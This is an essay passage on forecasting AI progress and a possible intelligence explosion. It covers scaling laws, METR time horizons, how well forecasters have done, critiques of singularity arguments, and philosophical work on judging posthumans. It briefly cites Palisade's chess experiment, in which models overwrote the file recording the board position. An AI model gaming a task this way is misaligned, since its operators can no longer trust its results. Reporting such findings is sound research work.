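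The most detailed published criticism of the model, by a physicist who writes as titotal, appeared in June 2025. It concerned the part that forecasts when the first superhuman programmer will arrive. One version assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. This is another finite-time singularity. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, task length becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Starting with tasks a thousand times shorter would delay a milestone 15 doublings away by only about six months. The forecast therefore depended little on AI's present abilities, which should matter a great deal. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model.

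The scenario's dates also reflected choices made outside the model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast to 2028 before publication. The group kept the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier models in December 2025. In the new model, AI first automates coding, then the judgement researchers use to choose experiments, and then an intelligence explosion follows. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the group now expected smaller speed-ups from AI that could do only part of the work. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late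 2029 to mid-2028. That median is for when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a further update from November, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Within a year of publication, the group's estimate of one assumption's effect changed by several years, which is a large change for an event it expects within a few years. Still, people should revise forecasts when they learn something new, and the group had said it would move its dates in both directions.

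### What Hanson and Thorstad doubt

Robin Hanson, who organized the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, accepts that growth could accelerate. In a 2008 essay he pointed out that the world economy doubled about every thousand years when most people farmed and about every fifteen years after the Industrial Revolution. He thought the economy might double every few weeks if machines set off another jump of similar size.

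Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that a technology could bring explosive growth only by raising the returns on almost every kind of investment, because people already choose the most profitable projects first. If a machine greatly improved software but not farming, building or transport, investors would soon run out of good projects. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson also rejected the idea that a single AI could outgrow everyone else. He thought progress comes from many small innovations spread across the economy, and that whoever makes them has to trade with everyone else.

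Yudkowsky replied that in human evolution, further gains in intelligence did not become prohibitively hard to find, and they had enormous effects. Our brains are only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the difference arose in a few million years, but people have reached the Moon. Hanson credits much of the human advantage to culture, which let people accumulate one another's discoveries. If he is right, a brilliant machine on its own would be closer in ability to a clever ape than to a civilization. This argument is weaker for the systems of 2026, which are trained on most of human culture and can run in millions of copies.

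The most systematic criticism comes from Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, who attacks the assumption that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.
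- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous, the whole is only ten times as fast.
- Physical limits get in the way. The smallest features of transistors are already only about ten atoms across.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

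Thorstad finds little in earlier arguments to outweigh these reasons. Chalmers suggested that a small increase in design ability can bring a large increase in what people design. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have invented nothing. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many generations of machines.

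In Bostrom's more explicit 2014 model, the rate at which AI improves is the effort applied to improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom supported this assumption with Moore's law, supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But chip companies had to increase their research about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep up that pace, so Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

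That is a good objection to Bostrom's model, but not to the economists' condition. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so *r* in the research equation was about 5, far above 1. Ideas did become harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors. Falling research productivity therefore isn't enough to rule out an explosion. The example doesn't show that one is coming, though, because the chips did not do the research and chip companies needed increasingly expensive factories as well as ideas.

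Ord's problem of scale applies to part of Thorstad's evidence about intelligence and computing power. Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs, but linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. This objection doesn't work against his evidence from weather forecasting and protein folding.

In Thorstad's bottleneck example, a process speeds up tenfold and then stops, which falls far short of producing machines that exceed us as we exceed mice. But Chan and colleagues calculate a speed-up of that size, and it would fit several years of AI progress into as many months. Somebody can therefore accept most of Thorstad's argument and still expect the acceleration that worries Chan and colleagues. His demand for strong evidence applies to the longer extrapolation to vastly superhuman machines,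 for which the models have no supporting data.

### Playing the transition out

Role-play exercises include human behavior that these models leave out, such as a president panicking or a company breaking a promise. In Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin of Cambridge University and others developed, teams play governments and technology companies over several years of imagined AI progress. They decide what to research, whom to trust and whether to sign agreements, and facilitators work out the results. The designers wanted to explore possible futures and let decision-makers experience problems they might otherwise only read about.

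In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues reviewed 43 games that facilitators had run over four years. They reported that races between the teams were destabilizing, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Stolen technology and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. The review relied on the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison, so it is better evidence of what players find tempting or difficult than of how often these events would happen in reality.

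The 43 games also cannot be treated as 43 samples of the future. The designers decide in advance which technologies are possible, what they lead to and how dangerous they are. If the rules make advanced AI arrive within a decade, it does so in every game. Most players are not the people who would make the real decisions, and they know that nobody will die if they take risks. When a game produces a superintelligence, a human has to decide what it does, and Vingean uncertainty suggests that nobody can do this well.

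The AI Futures Project ran about 25 similar exercises while writing *AI 2027*. The exercises may well have made the scenario's politicians and executives more believable, but they could not test its dates because the organizers had set the pace of AI progress themselves. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for an intelligence explosion by running war games of one and drawing up emergency plans.

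Military history suggests that such games can make events less surprising without predicting them. American naval officers spent much of the 1920s and 1930s playing out a war against Japan at the Naval War College. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had studied there and commanded the Pacific Fleet in the real war, later wrote that so many people had played it in so many ways that nothing surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. He was probably overstating the games' success. Even if he was right, the officers had imagined many different wars and could not have said beforehand which one they would fight.

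## How well has the approach to such AI been forecast so far?

Nobody can check a forecast of the transition to superintelligence until the transition happens. But people have been predicting the progress of AI for more than sixty years, and many of their predictions can now be checked. Some forecasters used measurements of small models to calculate what a large one would do, others extended a trend, and others gave their best judgement.

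### From small models to large ones

Developers of language models can test whether later properties follow from earlier states in something close to laboratory conditions. They train and measure a series of small models, then calculate how a much larger one will perform before training it. They also know their starting conditions far better than anyone knows those of a society.

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, training data and computing power grow. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one in 2022:

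*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of about 1.94. A model with ten times as many of each needs about a hundred times the computing power and should reach about 1.81.

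OpenAI used a curve of this kind to forecast the final loss of GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Its researchers fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began. The actual loss was very close to the forecast. The researchers also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, which they grouped by difficulty, leaving out the 15 hardest. Those forecasts were mostly good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

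A model's loss is hard to translate into anything a user would notice. The fall from 1.94 to 1.81 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 16 per cent instead of 14. Those figures don't show whether the larger model can write a working program.

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that people could not have predicted some abilities of large models by extrapolating from the performance of smaller ones. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a looser definition than Bedau's. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost every arithmetic problem wrong, and accuracy rose sharply only at about 13 billion parameters.

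Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right with probability *p* gets a whole *k*-digit answer right with probability *p*^*k*. For a ten-digit answer, as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1 per cent to 3, 35 and 82 per cent. Counting only perfect answers can therefore make steady improvement on each digit look like the sudden appearance of an ability. Schaeffer's group found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods.

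This explains many jumps well, but it is of limited help to forecasters. People often care about the all-or-nothing score, since a bank transfer with nine of ten account digits right still goes to the wrong account. Forecasters can calculate that score from a forecast of *p*, but small errors in *p* become large errors in the score. On a task with 50 steps, a forecast of 0.95 per step implies success 8 per cent of the time, and a forecast of 0.98 implies 36 per cent.

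Some jumps also appear in the loss. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes small models that learned ten basic algorithms. Their loss hardly moved over a wide range of computing power and then dropped suddenly. The researchers found that useful intermediate steps had formed inside the models before the drop. Someone watching for those steps would have had a warning, but would have needed to know which ones to look for.

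In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to predict when abilities would emerge by giving small models extra training on the relevant task, which makes the sudden improvement appear in smaller models. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. By comparison, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss using models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of its computing power.

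### The same recipe, or a new one

The more recent results seem to conflict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a linear scaling law only 39 per cent of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Yet *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be predicted from the training budget alone.

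Both can be right if predictability depends on keeping the training recipe the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design, if they were trained on the same mix of data. Each task has its own curve relating loss to ability, and these curves vary widely and sometimes turn downwards. Developers also train their models further after the main run, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which this later training made models with similar computing budgets perform very differently. A company that repeats its recipe at ten times the scale therefore has a fair chance of predicting the result. But the leading companies keep changing their data and later training, partly to improve their models.

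Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the training records of open-source models instead of looking for a single formula. They then had it extend the record of a new model. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models it had not seen before. However, the method extends an existing record, so it cannot be used until the new model's training has begun.

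Forecasts of behaviour usually start later still, with a finished model. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic took a modest number of requests and estimated how likely each was to draw out a harmful response. From the pattern among the riskiest requests, they predicted the worst case among up to a thousand times as many requests. This partly solves the problem that small tests miss rare disasters, but it can't help anyone decide whether to train the model.

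All these methods also require a test whose scores they can predict. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes predicting which abilities a given model will develop from predicting all the abilities such models could ever develop. Before Palisade's chess experiment, nobody had plotted how readily models overwrite the file that records the position of the pieces, because nobody had thought of measuring it.

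### Extending the line

Forecasters can also ignore how a model works and extend a trend in what the best models can do. The most widely used trend comes from METR, which times human experts on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers run each model on each task six times and fit a logistic curve to its success rate. One way to write the curve is

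*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a human expert needs, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that a model can work alone for five hours. It also doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every five-hour task. On tasks near its own horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

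The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At the end of 2025 the best model had a horizon of about five hours. After two more years, a doubling time of 196 days would bring it to about 66 hours, less than two working weeks, while one of 89 days would bring it to about 1,470 hours, most of a working year. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's earlier set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

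Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, had to choose between these trends in January 2026. She guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and raised it to over 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

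Nobody could measure the time horizon precisely enough to grade her forecast. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the long tasks at least some of the time. In January, METR had roughly doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more, to 31, but it had timed humans on only five of them. On 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

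Another set of tasks became too easy for AI models about as quickly. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that the time horizon of models answering without written reasoning would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. That September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the horizon of OpenAI's new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wide margin because the model had solved nearly every task in the set. If the estimate is right, the model passed the 2028 forecast, and may have reached the end-of-decade one, within five months of the last data the researchers used.

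*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can mark, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

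### What the line measures

Equal steps on METR's chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ord's warning about scales applies here, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends it to every existing measure of AI. No score has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature.

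The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with a different problem, the short life of individual tests. It assumes that a model's score on a test is roughly

1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores rise. Epoch AI's researchers estimate all these numbers together from many models and many tests. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, the series can continue after the old test becomes too easy. On this index the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, nearly twice as fast as before.

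Five points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, which makes three doublings a year. The two measures therefore agree, but they share a weakness. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show an acceleration rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train AI. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

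In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such trends are badly misleading about real work. He compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own researchers' tasks, and calculated that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the index and METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long.

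Naam's comparison is fair if one reads METR's chart as a forecast of automation, but OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 per cent in October. The October rate ranged from 25 per cent for one kind of programming to 79 per cent for monitoring training runs. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and it sells the agents. Even when a model completes a task four times out of five, a person may still need to check it every time.

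Well-informed people also failed to foresee how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026. After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected much either.

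Outsiders can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

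### What forecasters expected

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000. The same year, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Regardless of the decade, more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the statement, which is close enough to interest an audience but too far away to be checked soon. The experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to earlier predictions that had already failed.

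Surveys ask large groups of researchers for forecasts rather than relying on volunteers. The project AI Impacts has run the best-known ones. In 2016 it asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. ChatGPT was released between those last two surveys.

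The researchers were not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic about smaller steps. In 2016 they expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but it could do so several years earlier. The wording of the questions had a large effect on the forecasts. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better than people, and others when machines would do every *occupation* better. The first group's date was 2047 and the second's was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so these are nearly the same question, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

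Forecasts of the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus have moved both earlier and later. In 2020 its users expected one in about fifty years. By early 2025 the median forecast had fallen to 2031, but in July 2026 it was October 2032, even though most measures of AI had kept rising as fast as ever. People can accept a trend in test scores and still doubt that it will lead to general intelligence soon.

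Forecasts for a single year are easier to grade. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
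| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests, including some on which scores had changed a great deal. The best FrontierMath score, for example, was 2 per cent when the survey opened. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used a statistical method to predict a score of 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which was no more accurate than the crowd's forecast. The forecasters made larger mistakes about events outside the tests. Revenue was nearly twice what they forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they forecast. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance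 that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

These forecasters mostly followed AI closely and expected fast progress. More conventional experts have tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In its late 2025 survey, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, solving five of the 15 problems. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, so the jump may have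 been smaller than it looks.

AI soon came close to the panel's next forecast of this kind. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

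A tournament the institute held in 2022 showed the same pattern. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

Many people have expected too much of AI. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and a 60 per cent chance, from the AI commentator Aidan McLau, that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Neither happened. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on specific tests, but those who named an early date for something like general intelligence have so far mostly been too early.

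### Grading *AI 2027*

Most scenarios are too vague to grade, but *AI 2027* contained many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that events in 2025 had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a quantity predicted to rise by 10 points in a period would rise by 6.5. The group averaged the results by category because nearly half the predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75 per cent. In July 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent.

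The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5 per cent by the middle of 2025, below the predicted 85. AI had also sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it was helping at the start. Progress in the length of coding tasks was at 66 per cent of the pace on their published graph, but that graph contained an error. Measured against their corrected curve, progress was at 104 per cent of the predicted pace.

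The scenario runs for about 32 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same events would take about 49 months and superintelligence would arrive in May 2029, or in November 2028 after about 43 months at 75 per cent. This calculation assumes that the second half of the scenario is right about everything except speed. The predictions graded so far concern revenue, chips and test scores, not machines that improve themselves.

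Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, already had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he published a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose writer also worked on *AI 2027*, he got nearly everything right, though AI mastered the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not come. When many people publish forecasts, somebody is likely to do well by luck, so one striking success is weaker evidence of skill than a second or third by the same person.

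The group's model used METR's time horizons to predict when coding would be automated, but by May 2026 METR could no longer measure them reliably. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced changes to the model and its evidence, which now included revenue and how much AI speeds up its users' work. The forecast dates then moved slightly earlier.

### Five years and twenty-five

Tetlock's best-known study, published in 2005, followed 284 experts who made tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics over nearly two decades. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends will continue. In 2015 he wrote that their accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. The superforecasters who later beat intelligence analysts did so mostly on questions settled within a year.

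Some things can be predicted further ahead than others. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead on matters that change slowly. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire the bomb, but specialists in national borders had no such advantage. Building a bomb takes years of visible work. Chip factories and power stations are more like this than AI's abilities, which can change with a single new model.

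In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. They defined it as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Their median forecasts were a one-in-four chance that it arrives by 2039 and a one-in-four chance that it arrives after 2065. The 2050 date is 24 years after the survey, far beyond the range at which Tetlock found experts reliable about most subjects.

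They also disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the total variation in the panel's forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts.

Disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each made up about half of the total variance. Suppose half the experts expect an event in 2035 and half in 2045, and all of them give their date a standard deviation of five years. Both variances are then 25, and the total is 50. Someone who asks only one of these experts will get a standard deviation of five years, while the figure for the whole panel is about seven.

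Disagreement on this scale suggests that the available evidence doesn't settle the question, since these people have seen much of the same evidence. Further evidence might still settle it. Geologists argued for half a century about whether continents move, until surveys of the ocean floor in the 1950s and 1960s resolved the dispute. New evidence about AI arrives every month and has narrowed some disputes about test scores, but it has done much less to narrow disputes about what superintelligent machines would do.

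In its 2022 tournament, the institute also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent and the median AI specialist 3 per cent, and months of paid debate hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer. Three years later, when many of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled, the institute found that the participants most worried about extinction had answered them about as accurately as those least worried.

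## How should people decide about a transition they cannot foresee?

Companies and governments have to make decisions about AI while forecasters still disagree about where it leads. People often decide without knowing what will happen, but they usually know how good or bad each outcome would be. A farmer who can't predict the rain still knows how bad a ruined harvest would be. Roden thinks we might lack even this knowledge about posthumans, because we might be unable to judge their lives at all.

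### The posthuman impasse

People could account for the posthumans they may create by working out beforehand whether creating them would be right. Or they could discount them and consider only how new technology affects humans and slightly enhanced humans. Roden thinks that accounting may be impossible if posthumans are very unlike us, but that discounting is irresponsible because our own technology would have produced them. He calls this the "posthuman impasse".

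Roden illustrates this with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which trading programs run an economy too fast for anyone with a personal consciousness to follow, and dismantle inhabited planets for more productive uses. Readers know this is dreadful because Stross wrote it that way, but people who met real posthumans would have no author to guide their judgment. Roden adds that we can't assume a world with only posthumans would be worse than one with only humans.

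Familiar moral standards might not apply to posthumans. Liberals, for example, value a person's ability to form and revise an idea of a good life, but a posthuman that was a swarm of linked machines with no sense of self might not experience itself as having a life that could go well or badly. In 2010 Roden raised this problem for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human capacities. They judge technologies by principles such as personal autonomy, which might not apply to some of the beings those technologies produced.

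People can partly judge a posthuman future by what it would lack. A future without friendship would lack something valuable, whether or not friendship is essential to being human. The judgement is only partial because such a future might also contain good things that nobody has thought of. The impasse would be easier to escape if humans had an essence, since people could then judge each kind of posthuman by the essential human property it had lost, much as some theologians describe God only by saying what he is not. Roden rejects both this method and essences.

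### Creating posthumans in order to judge them

Roden escapes the impasse by claiming that anyone who wants to evaluate posthumans has an interest in creating some or becoming one. In a bolder 2011 summary, he called anything less than a commitment to engineering posthumans an "uninformed rejection" of their value. He also preferred becoming posthuman to watching, because those who changed might be able to shape posthuman life.

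An objection comes from the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes an activity that might cause widespread harm. Roden replies that a very strict version defeats itself because it forbids every choice with uncertain long-run effects, including giving up a technology that people depend on. A milder version requires people to hold back only when there is reasonable evidence of danger. But if disconnections are as unpredictable as he argues, people will get that evidence only when one is about to begin. He concludes that even cautious people must get close enough to a disconnection to identify the danger, so trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable precaution.

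This argument mistakes the purpose of evaluation. A doctor considering prescribing a new drug should find out whether it is safe. That duty exists to protect her patients, so it gives her no reason to test the drug by giving it to all of them. If she never prescribes the drug, she has nothing to check. Roden could reply that other people are already developing the technology and that posthumans may appear anyway. That would be a good reason to study the technology, but not to speed up its development.

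What people learn from a trial is also worth much less if they can't act on it. Suppose there is an even chance that posthumans would turn out well, with a value of 100 on some scale, and an even chance that they would turn out badly, at a cost of 1,000. If people could undo a bad result at a cost of 10, the expected value of trying would be

½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45.

If they couldn't undo it, the expected value would be

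½ × 100 − ½ × 1,000 = −450.

People would learn the same thing from a reversible trial as from an irreversible one, but they could use it only if the trial was reversible. Nobody knows the real figures, but the reversible trial is better whenever people would lose less by undoing a bad result than by living with it. A disconnection might be impossible to undo, because posthumans can by definition manage without us. If it killed everyone who wanted to know what posthumans were like, they could not use what they had learned.

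In 1998, Nick Bostrom drew a different practical conclusion from total ignorance. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, he wrote, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, since they couldn't tell what their actions would lead to. The same argument counts against Roden's hope that people who became posthuman could shape posthuman life. To shape it, they would need some idea of what different alterations would lead to, and then they could probably tell that some were dangerous.

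Roden also claimed in 2011 that precaution makes sense only when people know the worst case. But knowing that some mushrooms kill gives people good reason not to eat one they can't identify, even if they don't know what the deadliest mushroom does. Roden himself says that some disconnections could lead to the rapid extinction of all humans, which is bad enough to justify caution even if something worse is possible.

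### Choosing to become a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul found a similar problem in ordinary life. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) begins with an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted, but they tell you that only a vampire can understand what it is like (Paul, *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, 2019). Their delight may not be good evidence, because the bite may have changed what they want.

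Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes what you care about most. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Many people try to decide whether to have one by imagining life as a parent and comparing it with the life they have. Paul thinks they can't do this, because they don't know what being a parent will be like for them or what they will be like afterwards.

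The difficulty is easiest to see in the usual formula for a rational choice, which adds up the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability:

expected value = Σ P(outcome) × V(outcome).

The farmer knows the value of each outcome but is unsure of the probabilities. Someone facing a transformative choice can't assign some of the values either. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, call this ignorance rather than uncertainty.

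Her solution is much like Roden's. You ask whether you want to discover what being a vampire is like, however it turns out, rather than whether you would enjoy it. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of the book, objects that many people, including him, don't value such discoveries for their own sake. He also doubts that the problem is as serious as she thinks, because you can predict whether you will like being a vampire without knowing what it is like, as long as you know how you are likely to respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an example that supports him, in which it would be perfectly rational to look inside a mystery box because it has pleased everyone who looked, though none of them can describe what they experienced.

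Nobody has seen what posthumans would be like. The first people to create them would have no one to ask, unlike prospective parents, who can question millions of people who have had children and can often find some who resemble them.

The two choices also differ in whom they affect. A couple's decision to have a child matters mostly to their family, and other couples can decide differently. Everyone might have to live with posthumans, including those who voted against creating them. Bykvist notes that Paul deliberately sets moral considerations aside, and *Choosing to be changed* argues that anyone who decides purely to discover something will ignore morally relevant reasons. Curiosity may be a good enough reason to try a strange fruit, but it does not justify an experiment that could affect everyone.

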